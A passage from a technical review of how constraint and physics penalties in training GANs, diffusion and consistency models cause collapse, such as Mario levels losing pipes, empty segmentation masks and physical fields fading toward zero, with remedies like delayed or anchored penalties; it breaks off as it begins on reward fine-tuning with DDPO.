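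As an example, take one cell of a game level and the cell below it. Let x be the probability that the generator puts a top-left pipe tile in the upper cell, and y the probability that it puts a left body tile in the lower one. Of the four combinations, only a top without a body breaks the rule. If the generator draws the two cells independently, that combination has probability x(1 − y), so the semantic loss is

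$$-\log\big(1-x(1-y)\big)$$

With x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, the valid combinations have a total probability of 0.92 and the loss is about 0.083. The loss falls to zero if y rises to 1, so that every top has a body, or if x falls to 0, so that there are no tops.

When a rule has more conditions, there are more ways to satisfy it by leaving something out. Ahmed and colleagues use the rule that if A and B are both present, C must be present too. If A, B and C have probabilities a, b and c, the loss is −log(1 − ab(1 − c)), which is about 0.134 when each probability is one half. Seven of the eight possible combinations satisfy the rule, and six of those lack A, B or both.

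### Why omission is often the easier fix

Training follows the slope of the loss. For the two-tile rule, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}=\frac{1-y}{1-x(1-y)},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial y}=\frac{-x}{1-x(1-y)}$$

Reducing x slightly lowers the loss in proportion to 1 − y, and raising y by the same amount lowers it in proportion to x. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, removing tops is eight times as effective as adding bodies. Removal is more effective whenever x + y is below 1, as is normal for a rare object that the generator can't yet draw. The same threshold applies to changes in log-odds, which networks adjust more directly.

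*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias and demonstrates it with a small classifier. The data had four clusters, each with its own colour and shape, and all the blue items were circles. The classifier was given the shape labels and a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". It started with the right colours but stopped classifying anything as blue. Most examples were neither blue nor circular, and each of them pushed it slightly towards denying the "if" part. Under "if circle, then blue", it even got shapes wrong, despite having the labels. To reduce the bias, the paper gives less weight to examples whose loss is already low.

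He and colleagues base their loss on fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false. Di Liello and colleagues criticize fuzzy losses because two equivalent wordings of a rule can give different results, whereas the semantic loss depends only on the rule's meaning. For the two-tile rule, however, He and colleagues' fuzzy formula, 1 − x + xy, is exactly the probability inside the semantic loss, so the slopes of both losses favour omission in the same way.

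### Vanishing pipes

Di Liello and colleagues trained CANs on *Super Mario Bros.* levels cut into grids of 14 by 28 tiles. The seven maps with pipes gave 1,404 training examples. A pipe has a top-left and a top-right tile above one or more pairs of body tiles. A single formula covering every possible arrangement of pipes would have been enormous, so the team applied a small rule to each 2-by-2 window. Each level has 351 such windows, but levels generated by a plain GAN average only 7.8 pipe tiles. Most windows therefore contain no pipe, like the many irrelevant examples in the classifier experiment.

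When λ was large, the generator could stop producing pipes, because levels without pipes satisfied the rule, or it could learn to always put them in the same positions. The paper describes both failures in words but gives figures only for the final setting.

The pipes may stay in fixed positions partly because the generator draws each tile independently once the noise input is set. The two-tile loss is then exactly zero only if x is 0 or y is 1, so at least one of the two tiles can no longer vary. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves the general result and gives the example of two traffic lights that must not both be on. Independent outputs can't always satisfy that rule while leaving it uncertain which light is on. The generator can still place pipes differently for different noise inputs, but if its output depends only weakly on the noise, the pipes will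 stay in the same places.

Researchers disagree about whether the semantic loss also biases training towards such fixed answers. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that the bias in the traffic-light example came from a truncated version of the loss, and reproduces the bias with that version. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that even when independent outputs can represent the right answer, training may not find it.

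The pipes vanished because of a failure in training, in which the generator learned to comply by leaving pipes out before it had learned to draw them. The objective does not explain the loss. Real Mario pipes all have the same structure, so the training levels should incur no penalty, and the penalty does not conflict with the task. This also holds for the Wasserstein GAN that the team used, which measures the distance between distributions differently, since that distance is also zero only when the distributions match.

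Di Liello and colleagues' remedy was to train without the penalty for the first 5,000 of 12,000 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data), then raise λ linearly from zero to 0.2. This fits the diagnosis because, by the time the penalty starts, the generator should be likely to draw both parts of a pipe in some places. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.8, adding bodies is 4.5 times as effective as removing tops, so the penalty mainly improves the pipes.

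| | Plain GAN | CAN |
|---|---|---|
| Valid levels | 47.6% | 83.2% |
| Pipe tiles per level | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Average distance between levels | 0.0115 | 0.0110 |
| Training time | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 2 min |

The CAN kept about 82% of the pipe tiles because the team had chosen 0.2 as the highest weight that kept at least 80% of them. A higher weight would presumably have raised validity further and removed more pipes.

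Some of the gain in validity may also have come from leaving pipes out. The average level lost 1.4 pipe tiles, and the smallest complete pipe has four. If the CAN left out only pipes of that size, about 35% of levels lost one. The share of valid levels rose by about 36 percentage points, so missing pipes could account for much of the gain. However, the sample levels in the paper show well-formed pipes from the CAN and broken ones from the plain GAN.

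The average distance between levels could not have shown whether the generator was leaving pipes out. It compares all the tiles in each pair of levels, and pipes make up only about 2% of tiles. If two levels differ in 60 tiles on average, 12 of them because of pipes, the average would fall to 48 whether the pipes vanished or every level had the same pipes in the same places. A little more variety in the bricks or the ground could hide either loss. In the experiment, the distance fell by about 4%, and the drop in the number of pipes may be enough to explain that. A more direct test would have compared the number and positions of the pipes with those in the training levels.

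### What the proof covers

Di Liello and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, an ideal CAN generates only valid structures, even if some of its training examples are invalid. This is because the semantic loss must reach its minimum of zero at the optimum, and it is zero only when the probability of a valid structure is 1.

The proof does not establish coverage, because the semantic loss is zero for every distribution over valid structures. Even a generator that repeats a single level without pipes has zero loss. Ideally, a CAN would learn the intended distribution conditioned on validity, but the proof does not show that it does. Di Liello and colleagues fairly describe the result as a sanity check.

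They also tested a rule that a level must be playable, meaning a player can get from the left edge to the right. A separate network estimated which tiles a player could reach. The penalty began after 5,000 of 15,000 epochs, with λ at 0.01. The share of playable levels rose from 9.8% to 71.6% on one map and from 13.0% to 62.3% on another. A generator could satisfy this rule by leaving out obstacles and drawing a flat floor. They saw no significant loss of quality but did not report a diversity measure for these levels.

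If a rule requires an object, leaving it out breaks the rule, but the generator may still fail to comply. In *Controllable Game Level Generation*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2024) tried to generate playable Mario levels with exactly one, two or three pipes. One of their models, a Rumi-GAN, also learned from examples of what to avoid. When the target was three pipes, only 0.6% of its 500 levels had the right number, compared with 19.0% for a plain GAN trained only on three-pipe levels. With one or two pipes, the two models did about equally well. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the negative examples suppressed levels with the most pipes more than others, because the experiment used only one weight for those examples and the score doesn't distinguish too few pipes from too many.

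### Molecules and codes that force an object to appear

In another experiment, Di Liello and colleagues added a semantic loss to MolGAN, a GAN that generates small molecules and is also trained with a reward for three chemical properties. MolGAN was already prone to mode collapse, so in this case the constraint was a possible way to reduce it.

The generator had four extra on-off inputs, one each for carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. The rule was that a molecule must contain an atom if and only if that atom's input is on. During training, each input was on about as often as molecules in the data contain that atom. The generator can't satisfy the rule by never using nitrogen, because it can't change its inputs, and a molecule without nitrogen breaks the rule whenever the nitrogen input is on.

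| | MolGAN | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| Unique | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Diversity score | 91.0 | 98.8 |
| Drug-likeness | 47.0 | 51.8 |
| Ease of synthesis | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| Solubility | 65.0 | 73.6 |

The share of unique molecules hardly changed. At 2.5%, a thousand valid molecules include only about 25 different ones. Di Liello and colleagues write that the inputs slowed the fall in uniqueness, which let them train longer and get better molecules. They stopped training when uniqueness fell below a set level, which may be why the final values are so similar.

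The diversity score rose by almost eight points, but it measures how much the generated molecules differ from a random part of the dataset. Molecules could score high and still resemble each other. The figures for MolGAN also come from its original paper rather than a matched run, so the table is weak evidence that the semantic loss improved variety.

### Feasible people and missing people

In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Kim and Bansal (2022) measured what happens as the weight on a constraint increases. Traffic planners simulate cities with artificial residents generated from travel surveys. A survey misses many combinations of traits, such as age, job and income, that exist in the population. A generative model can produce some of the missing combinations, but it also produces impossible ones.

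Kim and Bansal treated about 1.07 million South Korean survey responses, each with 13 attributes, as a complete population and trained on 5% of them. The training sample contained only 11.7% of the population's distinct attribute combinations, although these covered 56.4% of the people in the population.

The researchers could not write a rule for every impossible person, so they penalized each generated person by the distance to the nearest person in the training sample. Because they had data on the whole population, they could calculate exactly what share of generated people were possible (precision) and what share of real people the model covered (recall).

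As they raised the penalty weight on a Wasserstein GAN, precision rose steadily and recall fell. They plot this sweep and describe it in words. For the weight with the best balance between the two measures, they also give figures:

| | GAN without penalty | GAN with penalty | Training sample reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79.7% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Recall | 80.2% | 74.7% | 56.4% |
| Distinct combinations | 279,336 | 155,586 | 30,387 |

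The number of distinct combinations fell by 44%, far more than recall did. Some of the lost combinations were impossible, and the penalty was supposed to remove them. But recall weights each combination by the number of people who have it, so losing a combination that only one person has barely lowers it. Unusual people may therefore be the first to disappear from the artificial city.

The last column of the table shows a trivial solution, which is to copy people from the training sample. Copying brings the penalty to zero and precision to 100%, but it produces no new combinations. Unlike the pipe rule, this penalty conflicts with the goal, because it also penalizes real people who are missing from the sample.

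The drop in recall also depends on the model. Kim and Bansal applied the same penalty to a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing examples and rebuilding them. Its precision rose from 71.8% to 79.2%, while recall fell only from 81.0% to 79.9%. They also tried a term that rewards distance from the sample as a whole. For the GAN, a moderate weight on this term improved both precision and recall, but too high a weight reduced both.

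### Empty masks and blank images

Bielski and Favaro (2019), in *Emergence of Object Segmentation in Perturbed Generative Models*, trained a GAN to build images in layers, with a background, a foreground and a mask that determines where the foreground covers the background. They hoped the mask would trace the object, such as a car or a horse, without human labels. But the discriminator receives only the finished image, so the generator can put the whole scene, including the car, in the background and leave the mask empty.

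The mask can end up empty even without a size penalty, because the picture looks real either way and the GAN objective doesn't reward using the mask. One of the auxiliary loss terms makes this worse in principle, since it penalizes half-transparent mask pixels and an empty mask has none.

Bielski and Favaro responded by penalizing a mask only if it covered less than a minimum share of the picture, set between 15% and 25% depending on the object. They also shifted the foreground slightly at random, so that a badly cut object would look wrong. Without these shifts, the masks were almost useless even with the minimum. Lowering the minimum for cars from 25% to 5% made little difference. They conclude that the minimum helps to prevent empty masks, while the need for a realistic picture mostly determines the masks' size.

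Later layered generators use similar terms. *FurryGAN* (2022) penalizes small masks to stop the background from filling the whole picture, and *ILSGAN* (2022) sets a minimum mask area.

Yang, Bilen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Foreground-Background Segmentation from Improved Layered GANs*, found that a minimum mask size did not always work, and replaced it with an extra input that only the foreground and mask can use. Training rewards the generator if a second network can recover this input from the picture and from the mask. If the mask is empty, neither shows any trace of the input, so the generator gets no reward. They varied the weight of this reward on pictures of birds. To test the masks, they trained a third network on the generated pictures and measured how well its masks for real birds overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

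| | Minimum size only | Reward weight 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask overlap | 6.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| FID, full picture | 19.4 | 19.1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| FID, background alone | 20.9 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 99.5 | 107.1 | 120.2 |

The results change abruptly with the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the overlap is almost zero and the background alone scores as well as the full picture, which indicates that the bird is in the background. At 1, the masks work. Above 1, the pictures get worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the reward overwhelming the GAN's main objective.

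The FID of the full picture is almost the same with empty masks (17.6, at a weight of 0.5) as with good masks (17.8, at a weight of 10). The problem shows up only in measures aimed at the missing object, such as the overlap or the score for the background alone.

This sweep measures a shift towards empty masks, but it varies the strength of the remedy, and the finished pictures still contain birds. No published sweep seems to raise a penalty on ink or size until a generator produces blank images. Di Cerbo and colleagues mention that too much weight would produce all-black pictures, but they don't report measurements at a series of weights.

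*Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) may describe the closest thing to an ink penalty in use. Its method makes three-dimensional objects from written descriptions and rewards transparency to keep the scene from filling with material. An empty scene would be the most transparent, but the reward stops growing at a target level, and the choice of target affects the size of the object. With this cap, the scenes matched their descriptions best among the variants tested, 26.8% better than the baseline.

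## Physical-law penalties and fields that fade toward zero

Physical simulations produce fields, which are grids of numbers such as the pressure at each point in a block of rock. As the penalty weight grows, the outputs of some models shift towards a field that is close to zero everywhere, the equivalent of a blank page. Researchers have measured this shift at several weights.

The problem is older than generative models with physical penalties. A physics-informed neural network learns a single solution of an equation, partly by minimizing the squared residual, and *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) deals with networks that settle on a useless solution. Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024) applied the same penalty to diffusion models in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*. They warn that a model can have zero residual while producing the same solution every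 time, so they also keep the usual training on data.

### Penalizing a guess

A diffusion model estimates the clean field behind a noisy one, but many clean fields could have produced the same noisy field. The estimate that minimizes squared error is the average of these clean fields, weighted by their probabilities. This average is close to a single field when there is little noise, and becomes a blend of much of the dataset as the noise gets heavy.

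Bastek and colleagues penalize the squared residual of this guess, with weights that depend on the noise level:

$$w_t\,\|x_0-\hat{x}_0\|^2+\frac{c}{2\Sigma_t}\,\|R(\hat{x}_0)\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of the denoising error at noise level t, and $\Sigma_t$ is a variance that grows with the noise. The scale factor c serves as the penalty weight. Dividing by $\Sigma_t$ weakens the penalty at high noise, where the guess least resembles a finished field.

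The residual of an average can differ from the average of the residuals. Suppose the data are points on a circle of radius 1, and the residual is $\|x\|^2-1$. Two opposite points on the circle both have a residual of zero, but their average is the centre, where the residual is −1. Researchers call this difference the Jensen gap. It disappears for linear equations, because an average of solutions to a linear equation is also a solution.

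Because of the gap, a penalty can pull even a perfect denoiser away from its best guess. Bien and colleagues give a case where the equation holds everywhere on a sphere but the data lie only on a ring, like a circle of latitude. Suppose the sphere has radius 1 and the ring is at height 0.5 above its centre. When the noise hides where on the ring a point came from, the best guess is the centre of the ring, which lies inside the sphere. The penalty pushes the guess straight towards the pole. At a relative weight η of 0.52, their formula puts the guess at height 0.8. The size of the residual falls from 0.75 to 0.36, but the distance to every point on the ring grows from 0.87 to 0.92. As the weight increases further, the residual approaches zero and the distance approaches 1.

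Zhang, Wang and Zou (2025), in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*, found that the residual penalty conflicted with the denoising objective in training, significantly increasing the denoising loss on a synthetic fluid dataset. They instead train a diffusion model without the penalty, then train a second network to reproduce its finished samples in one step, penalizing only the second network's outputs.

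Bastek and colleagues had also tried to penalize something closer to a finished sample. In one version of their method, the model takes two quick denoising steps and the penalty applies to the result. They prove that, in an ideal setting, penalizing finished samples does not change the optimum, because the data already satisfy the equation.

### Six penalty weights on a circle

Bastek and colleagues tested their method on the unit circle. A small network learned from 10,000 points spread evenly around it, and the residual was again $\|x\|^2-1$. When they trained the network on the residual alone, all its samples converged to a single random point on the circle.

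Bastek and colleagues then trained on data and residual together at six values of c, using the two-step version, and drew 400 samples from each model. At very small values, the model behaved like an ordinary diffusion model. As c grew, the residual fell, but the samples increasingly gathered around one point. When c was far above 1, the distribution collapsed completely. The best value was 0.005, which reduced the residual while keeping the whole circle. They show the samples and their average residuals but give no measure of diversity, so it is hard to judge how quickly diversity fell as c grew.

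An even spread around the circle minimizes both terms at every finite weight, so the ideal optimum does not explain this collapse. A more likely cause is that a large c makes the residual's contribution to the gradient much larger than the data's. The network then trains almost as if on the residual alone, and little pushes it away from the first part of the circle it reaches.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They replaced the circle data with random points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around the centre. These points contain no information about the circle, but with the residual penalty, the model still produced points all around it, though less accurately. So even uninformative data can spread the samples out, as long as the data term has enough weight.

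### Errors that cost less near some solutions

When the solutions form a plain circle, a small error is penalized equally near all of them. In most physical problems, the penalty for the same error varies from solution to solution, and Bien and colleagues show how this variation can draw a model away from its data.

They take a training sample $x_0$ and another exact solution y, and suppose that the model's guesses scatter around one or the other with the same random error δ, which averages zero. Guesses centred on y have a larger expected denoising error. Expanding $\|y+\delta-x_0\|^2$ and averaging over δ shows that the increase is exactly $\|y-x_0\|^2$. The total loss is therefore lower around y whenever the saving in the penalty exceeds that amount:

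$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|R(x_0+\delta)\|^2-\|R(y+\delta)\|^2\big] > \|y-x_0\|^2$$

Suppose an error of typical size produces a residual of 2 near $x_0$ but only 0.2 near y. Moving to y then reduces the penalty by η(4 − 0.04). If y is 0.5 away from $x_0$, the move adds 0.25 to the denoising error, so it lowers the loss once η exceeds about 0.063.

Bien and colleagues call this preference for less sensitive solutions "avoidance." They call a move to a less sensitive solution "leakage" if that solution does not occur in the data. The residual is zero at both solutions, so penalizing it cannot prevent leakage.

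Both effects depend on errors, because if δ is zero, both residuals vanish and the inequality cannot hold. Avoidance therefore combines the two kinds of collapse, since imperfect predictions produce the errors and the objective then rewards moving. Averaging over possible clean fields is one source of error, so penalizing finished samples should help. But limited data, network size and training time also cause errors, so Bien and colleagues expect some of the preference to remain.

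The test problem, called the shocked circle, uses 20,000 data points on a unit circle in ten-dimensional space. The residual is zero on the whole unit sphere that contains the circle. A multiplying factor makes the residual up to 101 times as sensitive to errors in some parts of the circle as in others, without changing where it is zero.

| Penalty weight c | Mean residual | Sensitivity relative to data | Distance from the circle's plane |
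|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0091 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.58 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.36 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.23 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.0033 |

As the weight grew, the samples left the sensitive regions, and the residual at the typical sample became only a fifth as sensitive as for the data. In a control with constant sensitivity, the samples stayed evenly spread even at c = 1. This is strong evidence for avoidance. The evidence for leakage is weaker, because the distance from the plane grew tenfold but was still only 0.3% of the circle's radius.

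The control may have avoided the collapse that Bastek and colleagues saw on their own circle, where sensitivity was also constant, because its penalty weights were too low. Bien and colleagues penalized the guess rather than a two-step sample, and Bastek and colleagues had found that the best weights for a penalty on the guess are around a hundred times higher.

### Waves that lose their height

Burgers' equation is a simple model of a fluid in one dimension, in which waves steepen into sharp fronts called shocks:

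$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \tau}+u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \xi}-\nu\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial \xi^2}=0$$

Here u is the velocity at position ξ and time τ, and ν is the viscosity. A field of zeros solves the equation exactly. Errors near this solution also add especially little to the penalty, because the middle term multiplies the field by its own slope and both are small there. Near a shock, even a slight error can leave a large residual.

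Bien and colleagues trained diffusion models on simulated waves, using a range of penalty weights. In the table, a standard-deviation ratio closer to 1 is better, as is a lower MMD.

| Penalty weight c | Mean residual | MMD | Standard-deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 10⁻² | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.075 |
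| 10⁻¹ | 0.031 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.0096 | 1.2 | 0.084 |

At c = 1, the residual is 26 times lower than without a penalty, but the generated waves have less than a tenth of the variation of real ones, and their MMD is ten times that of the unpenalized model. The residual alone would therefore be misleading. This is the closest measured counterpart of the all-black or blank image. Fields this flat must also resemble each other, apart from their average level, so the samples lose variety as well as amplitude.

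Up to that point, the effects of raising the weight are uneven. The smallest weight already halves the residual but substantially worsens MMD. At middle weights the fields fade while the residual gets no better, and at c = 0.01 it is worse than with no penalty. Bien and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model receives different inputs in training and generation. In training, it receives noisy versions of real waves, and its residual on those falls steadily as the weight rises. In generation, from c = 10⁻⁴ upwards, its first guess from pure noise is almost constant, so every later step starts from a kind of input that never occurred in training. They trained each model only once, so some of the unevenness, such as the ratio of 0.33 at c = 0.1, may be chance.

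Avoidance cannot be the only reason for fading, because fields also fade when sensitivity is the same everywhere. The advection equation describes a wave that travels without changing shape. It is linear, so the same error produces the same residual around any solution. Yet the standard-deviation ratio fell from 0.51 without a penalty to 0.007 at c = 1, while the residual fell from 0.016 to 0.0009.

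A short calculation suggests why. The inequality above assumes that the errors stay the same size wherever the guesses are centred, but a network that outputs a weaker field usually makes smaller errors as well. Suppose that the network produces the right field plus an unrelated error, and then scales the sum by a factor a. For a linear equation that zero solves, the true field adds nothing to the residual, so the expected loss is

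$$(1-a)^2X+a^2E+\eta\,a^2\rho$$

where X is the squared size of the field, E that of the error, and ρ the squared residual that the error causes. The loss is lowest at

$$a=\frac{X}{X+E+\eta\rho}$$

With X = 1, E = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the best amplitude is 99% of the true one without a penalty, 50% at η = 1 and 9% at η = 10. A network with no errors would keep the full amplitude at any penalty weight, but for one that makes errors, the easiest way to reduce the residual they cause may be to shrink the whole field.

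The weighting schedule makes the problem worse. Bastek and colleagues lowered the penalty at high noise because the guess is least reliable there. But the weight of the denoising term falls even faster, as Bien and colleagues point out, so the penalty counts for more relative to the data as the guess becomes less reliable.

### When a penalty helps

Darcy flow describes a fluid seeping through porous material. Here, the fluid enters at one corner and leaves at the opposite one. The model generates both the permeability, which measures how easily fluid passes through each point, and the resulting pressure. Bien and colleagues also solved the equation for each generated permeability and compared the correct pressure with the generated pressure. The pressure error in the table is the typical relative difference between the two.

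| Penalty weight c | Mean residual | Pressure error | MMD | Standard-deviation ratio (pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 3.4% | 0.054 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 5.5% | 0.047 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 | 19% | 0.046 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.33 | 39% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.14 | 87% | 0.66 | 0.14 |

At c = 10⁻⁵, the residual fell from 6.0 to 0.28 without worsening MMD, and the pressure kept its normal variation, so a residual penalty does not always distort the distribution. But the pressure error rose from 3.4% to 19%, which makes the penalty's benefit less clear than it would be from the residual alone. The residual can fall while the pressure error rises because the residual depends on second derivatives, which magnify fine roughness, whereas the pressure error mostly reflects the overall shape.

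The residual is also a poor guide here because a completely flat pressure field would have a low one. Such a field does not solve the equation, since a source term drives the flow in the two corners, but those corners cover only about 3% of the grid. With a source strength of 10 there and zero elsewhere, a flat field would have a mean residual of about 0.31, almost as low as the successful run's and 19 times lower than the unpenalized model's. Only the other columns show that the run at c = 10⁻⁵ did not produce empty fields.

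Bastek and colleagues reported that their penalty reduced the Darcy residual by about two orders of magnitude without harming diversity. They based the claim about diversity on generated examples and on the denoising loss for test data, which eventually came close to that of an ordinary diffusion model. They also found that penalized models overfitted less, and took this as evidence that the penalty can improve what the model learns about the data.

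Later measurements are less favourable. *Physics vs Distributions* (Baldan, Guardone and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The physics-informed diffusion model had by far the lowest residual of the seven methods, at 0.022 compared with 4.159 for a model trained without physics. But its Wasserstein distance from the data was 0.031, about 50 times that of the model trained without physics. Baldan and colleagues treat physical and distributional accuracy as a trade-off, and propose improving the balance by combining the gradients of the two losses in a new way.

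The size of the harm remains uncertain. Chang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Physics-Informed Consistency Models via Structure-Preserving Training*, retested both methods on the same Darcy dataset. They got a distance of 0.098 for the physics-informed diffusion model and 0.27 for the method of Baldan and colleagues, which reverses the earlier ranking. The weight may also matter more than the method. Bastek and colleagues used c = 10⁻³ when they penalized the guess. Bien and colleagues got nearly flat pressure fields at that value, but they trained for less time and with smaller batches, so the two settings may not be equivalent.

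### Structures at the wrong kind of rest

During a chemical reaction, the atoms pass through a transition state, the arrangement at the top of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. The forces on all the atoms are zero there, so the force is a natural residual. But the forces are also zero in a stable molecule, which sits at an energy minimum. A transition state differs in that the energy falls both ways along exactly one direction and rises along all others.

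Bien and colleagues trained a model on about 14,000 reactions using flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Adding a penalty on the squared force reduced the share of generated structures with the curvature of a transition state from 57% to 36%. The average positions of the atoms hardly changed, so checking geometry alone would not have revealed the difference.

They consider the result consistent with leakage, because the force penalty can't distinguish a transition state from a stable molecule. That explanation is incomplete. Structures that had reached a stable arrangement would have small forces, but the typical largest force on an atom doubled, from 33.5 to 67.8 kcal/mol/Å, even though the penalty was meant to reduce forces. One possible reason is that the model exploited errors in the neural network used to estimate forces during training. The team evaluated the results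 with a more accurate method. If so, the structures would have small forces according to the network and large ones according to the accurate method, which could be checked directly.

### Anchoring the penalty to the data

Avoidance is possible because the penalty depends on how sensitive the residual is at the model's guess, and the model can change its guess. Bien and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity at the clean training sample. They replace the squared residual with

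$$\frac{\|J(x_0)\,(\hat{x}_0-x_0)\|^2}{\|J(x_0)\|_F^2+\gamma}$$

The matrix $J(x_0)$ describes how each part of the residual responds to a small change in each value of the field. The denominator sums the squares of its entries so that highly sensitive samples don't dominate training, and the tiny constant γ prevents division by zero.

For small errors around a training sample, this anchored penalty agrees with the ordinary one up to scale. Further away, the two differ because the anchored penalty keeps its matrix fixed at the training sample, so moving to another solution no longer reduces the penalty. In the comparison between $x_0$ and $y$, guesses centred on $x_0$ always have the lower expected loss.

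An ordinary penalty can score an output without using training data, whereas the anchored version compares the guess to a particular training sample and is zero when they match. In effect, the anchored penalty is a second denoising error that gives more weight to physically important mistakes, so it pulls the guess towards the data.

The table shows results for the two fluid problems at the weight that gave each method its lowest MMD, and for the molecules at tuned weights.

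| | No penalty | Ordinary penalty | Anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers: residual | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Burgers: MMD | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.037 |
| Darcy: residual | 6.0 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Darcy: MMD | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Darcy: pressure error | 3.4% | 19% | 4.7% |
| Valid transition states | 57% | 36% | 60% |

The anchored penalty improved the match to the data in every case. Its effect on the residual was more modest, particularly for Burgers' equation, where the residual fell by only 8%. When Bien and colleagues raised the weight until the residual matched the ordinary penalty's best value before collapse (0.11), the anchored model's MMD rose to 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary penalty. The anchored penalty therefore still has an advantage at equal physical accuracy, but a much smaller one. On the shocked circle, the anchored samples stayed evenly spread at every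 weight, but at c = 1 their residual was about seven times that of the ordinary penalty. Some of the ordinary penalty's physical accuracy evidently came from avoiding the difficult cases.

For linear equations, anchoring makes almost no difference because the sensitivity is the same everywhere. In the advection experiment, both penalties reduced the fields' variation to less than 1% of normal at the largest weights. Anchoring also fails on nonlinear problems when the weight is very large. At the highest weight for Darcy flow, the pressure kept only 31% of its normal variation and the pressure error reached 100%, the same as for a field of zeros.

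The theory has a similar limit because its proof considers one training sample at a time. A noisy input is compatible with many samples, and the anchored penalty weights their errors differently, so the best average guess can shift away from the ordinary one. In the ring-on-a-sphere example, the anchored penalty also pushes the guess upwards, away from the data.

### Learning the distribution first

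Chang and colleagues found the same problem in consistency models, which are trained to turn noise into a finished sample in one or a few steps. When they added a residual penalty, the models often produced fields that were nearly zero or too smooth. On simple shapes such as circles and ellipses, a model trained on the data and the constraint together covered only a small part of the shape.

To solve this, they first train the model on data alone and add the penalty only in a second stage, once the model can produce varied samples. This resembles the delayed penalty that kept pipes in the generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels. For the simple shapes, delaying the penalty was enough to preserve full coverage.

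Chang and colleagues used a version of Darcy flow in which each point has a permeability of either 3 or 12, with about equal probability. When they fine-tuned the whole model with the penalty, the generated permeabilities quickly collapsed to around 12, even though the model had learned both values before fine-tuning and the loss still included a term to preserve them. High permeability makes the pressure smoother and therefore easier to get right, so the model reduced its residual by generating easier problems.

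Changing the permeability, unlike leaving out pipes, remains an easy way to reduce the residual no matter how well the model has learned the data. *PIRF* (2025) also describes a model that had already learned its data before it was fine-tuned on a residual-based reward. The fine-tuning gave the lowest residual but visibly distorted the swirls in a turbulent flow. Discouraging changes to the network's weights reduced the distortion while keeping the residual low.

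Chang and colleagues prevent the model from lowering the penalty by changing the permeability. After the first stage, they copy the decoder, the part of the network that turns internal features into fields. The original decoder continues to produce the permeability, and they freeze it together with the features it uses. Only the copy, which produces the pressure, can learn from the penalty. This works like the on-off inputs in the molecule experiment, because the model can no longer change the part of the problem it is supposed to respond to. They generated 128 samples with and without freezing, and with the frozen decoder, both permeability values remained in roughly the right proportions.

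They also apply part of the penalty after a second refinement step, since one-step samples are rough and give noisy gradients. On the Darcy dataset used by Bastek and colleagues, the complete method reduced the residual by 44% and raised the Wasserstein distance only slightly, from 0.0185 before physical fine-tuning to 0.0193. The physics-informed diffusion model still had a residual eight times lower, but its distance from the data was five times as large.

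Freezing part of a model protects only that part. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of ordinary fluids, Chang and colleagues froze the decoder for the initial state and let the penalty shape the final state. With two sampling steps, fine-tuning cut the residual by about 65%, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data rose about fortyfold, from 0.003 to 0.124. With 17 steps, the divergence was only slightly higher than without the penalty, but the residual was just 3% lower.

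## Reward fine-tuning of image generators and the role of the KL penalty

Most of the physical models above were trained on data and a penalty at the same time. Reward fine-tuning of a pretrained image generator usually doesn't use the data, so little preserves the model's original diversity except stopping training early or adding a KL penalty.

A reward for small image files is a useful test case because it penalises detail. JPEG compression stores a smooth picture in fewer bytes than a busy one. A single flat colour takes about as few bytes as a picture can, just as a blank page has the fewest dark pixels in the digit example.

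### Two ways to train on a reward

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a series of decisions. Their method is called DDPO. At each step, the model takes a noisy image $x_t$ and draws a slightly cleaner one, $x_{t-1}$, from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre the network predicts. The reward r arrives only after the last step. Since each step has an exact probability, the slope of the expected reward J is (leaving out the prompt)

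$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\; r(x_0)\right]$$

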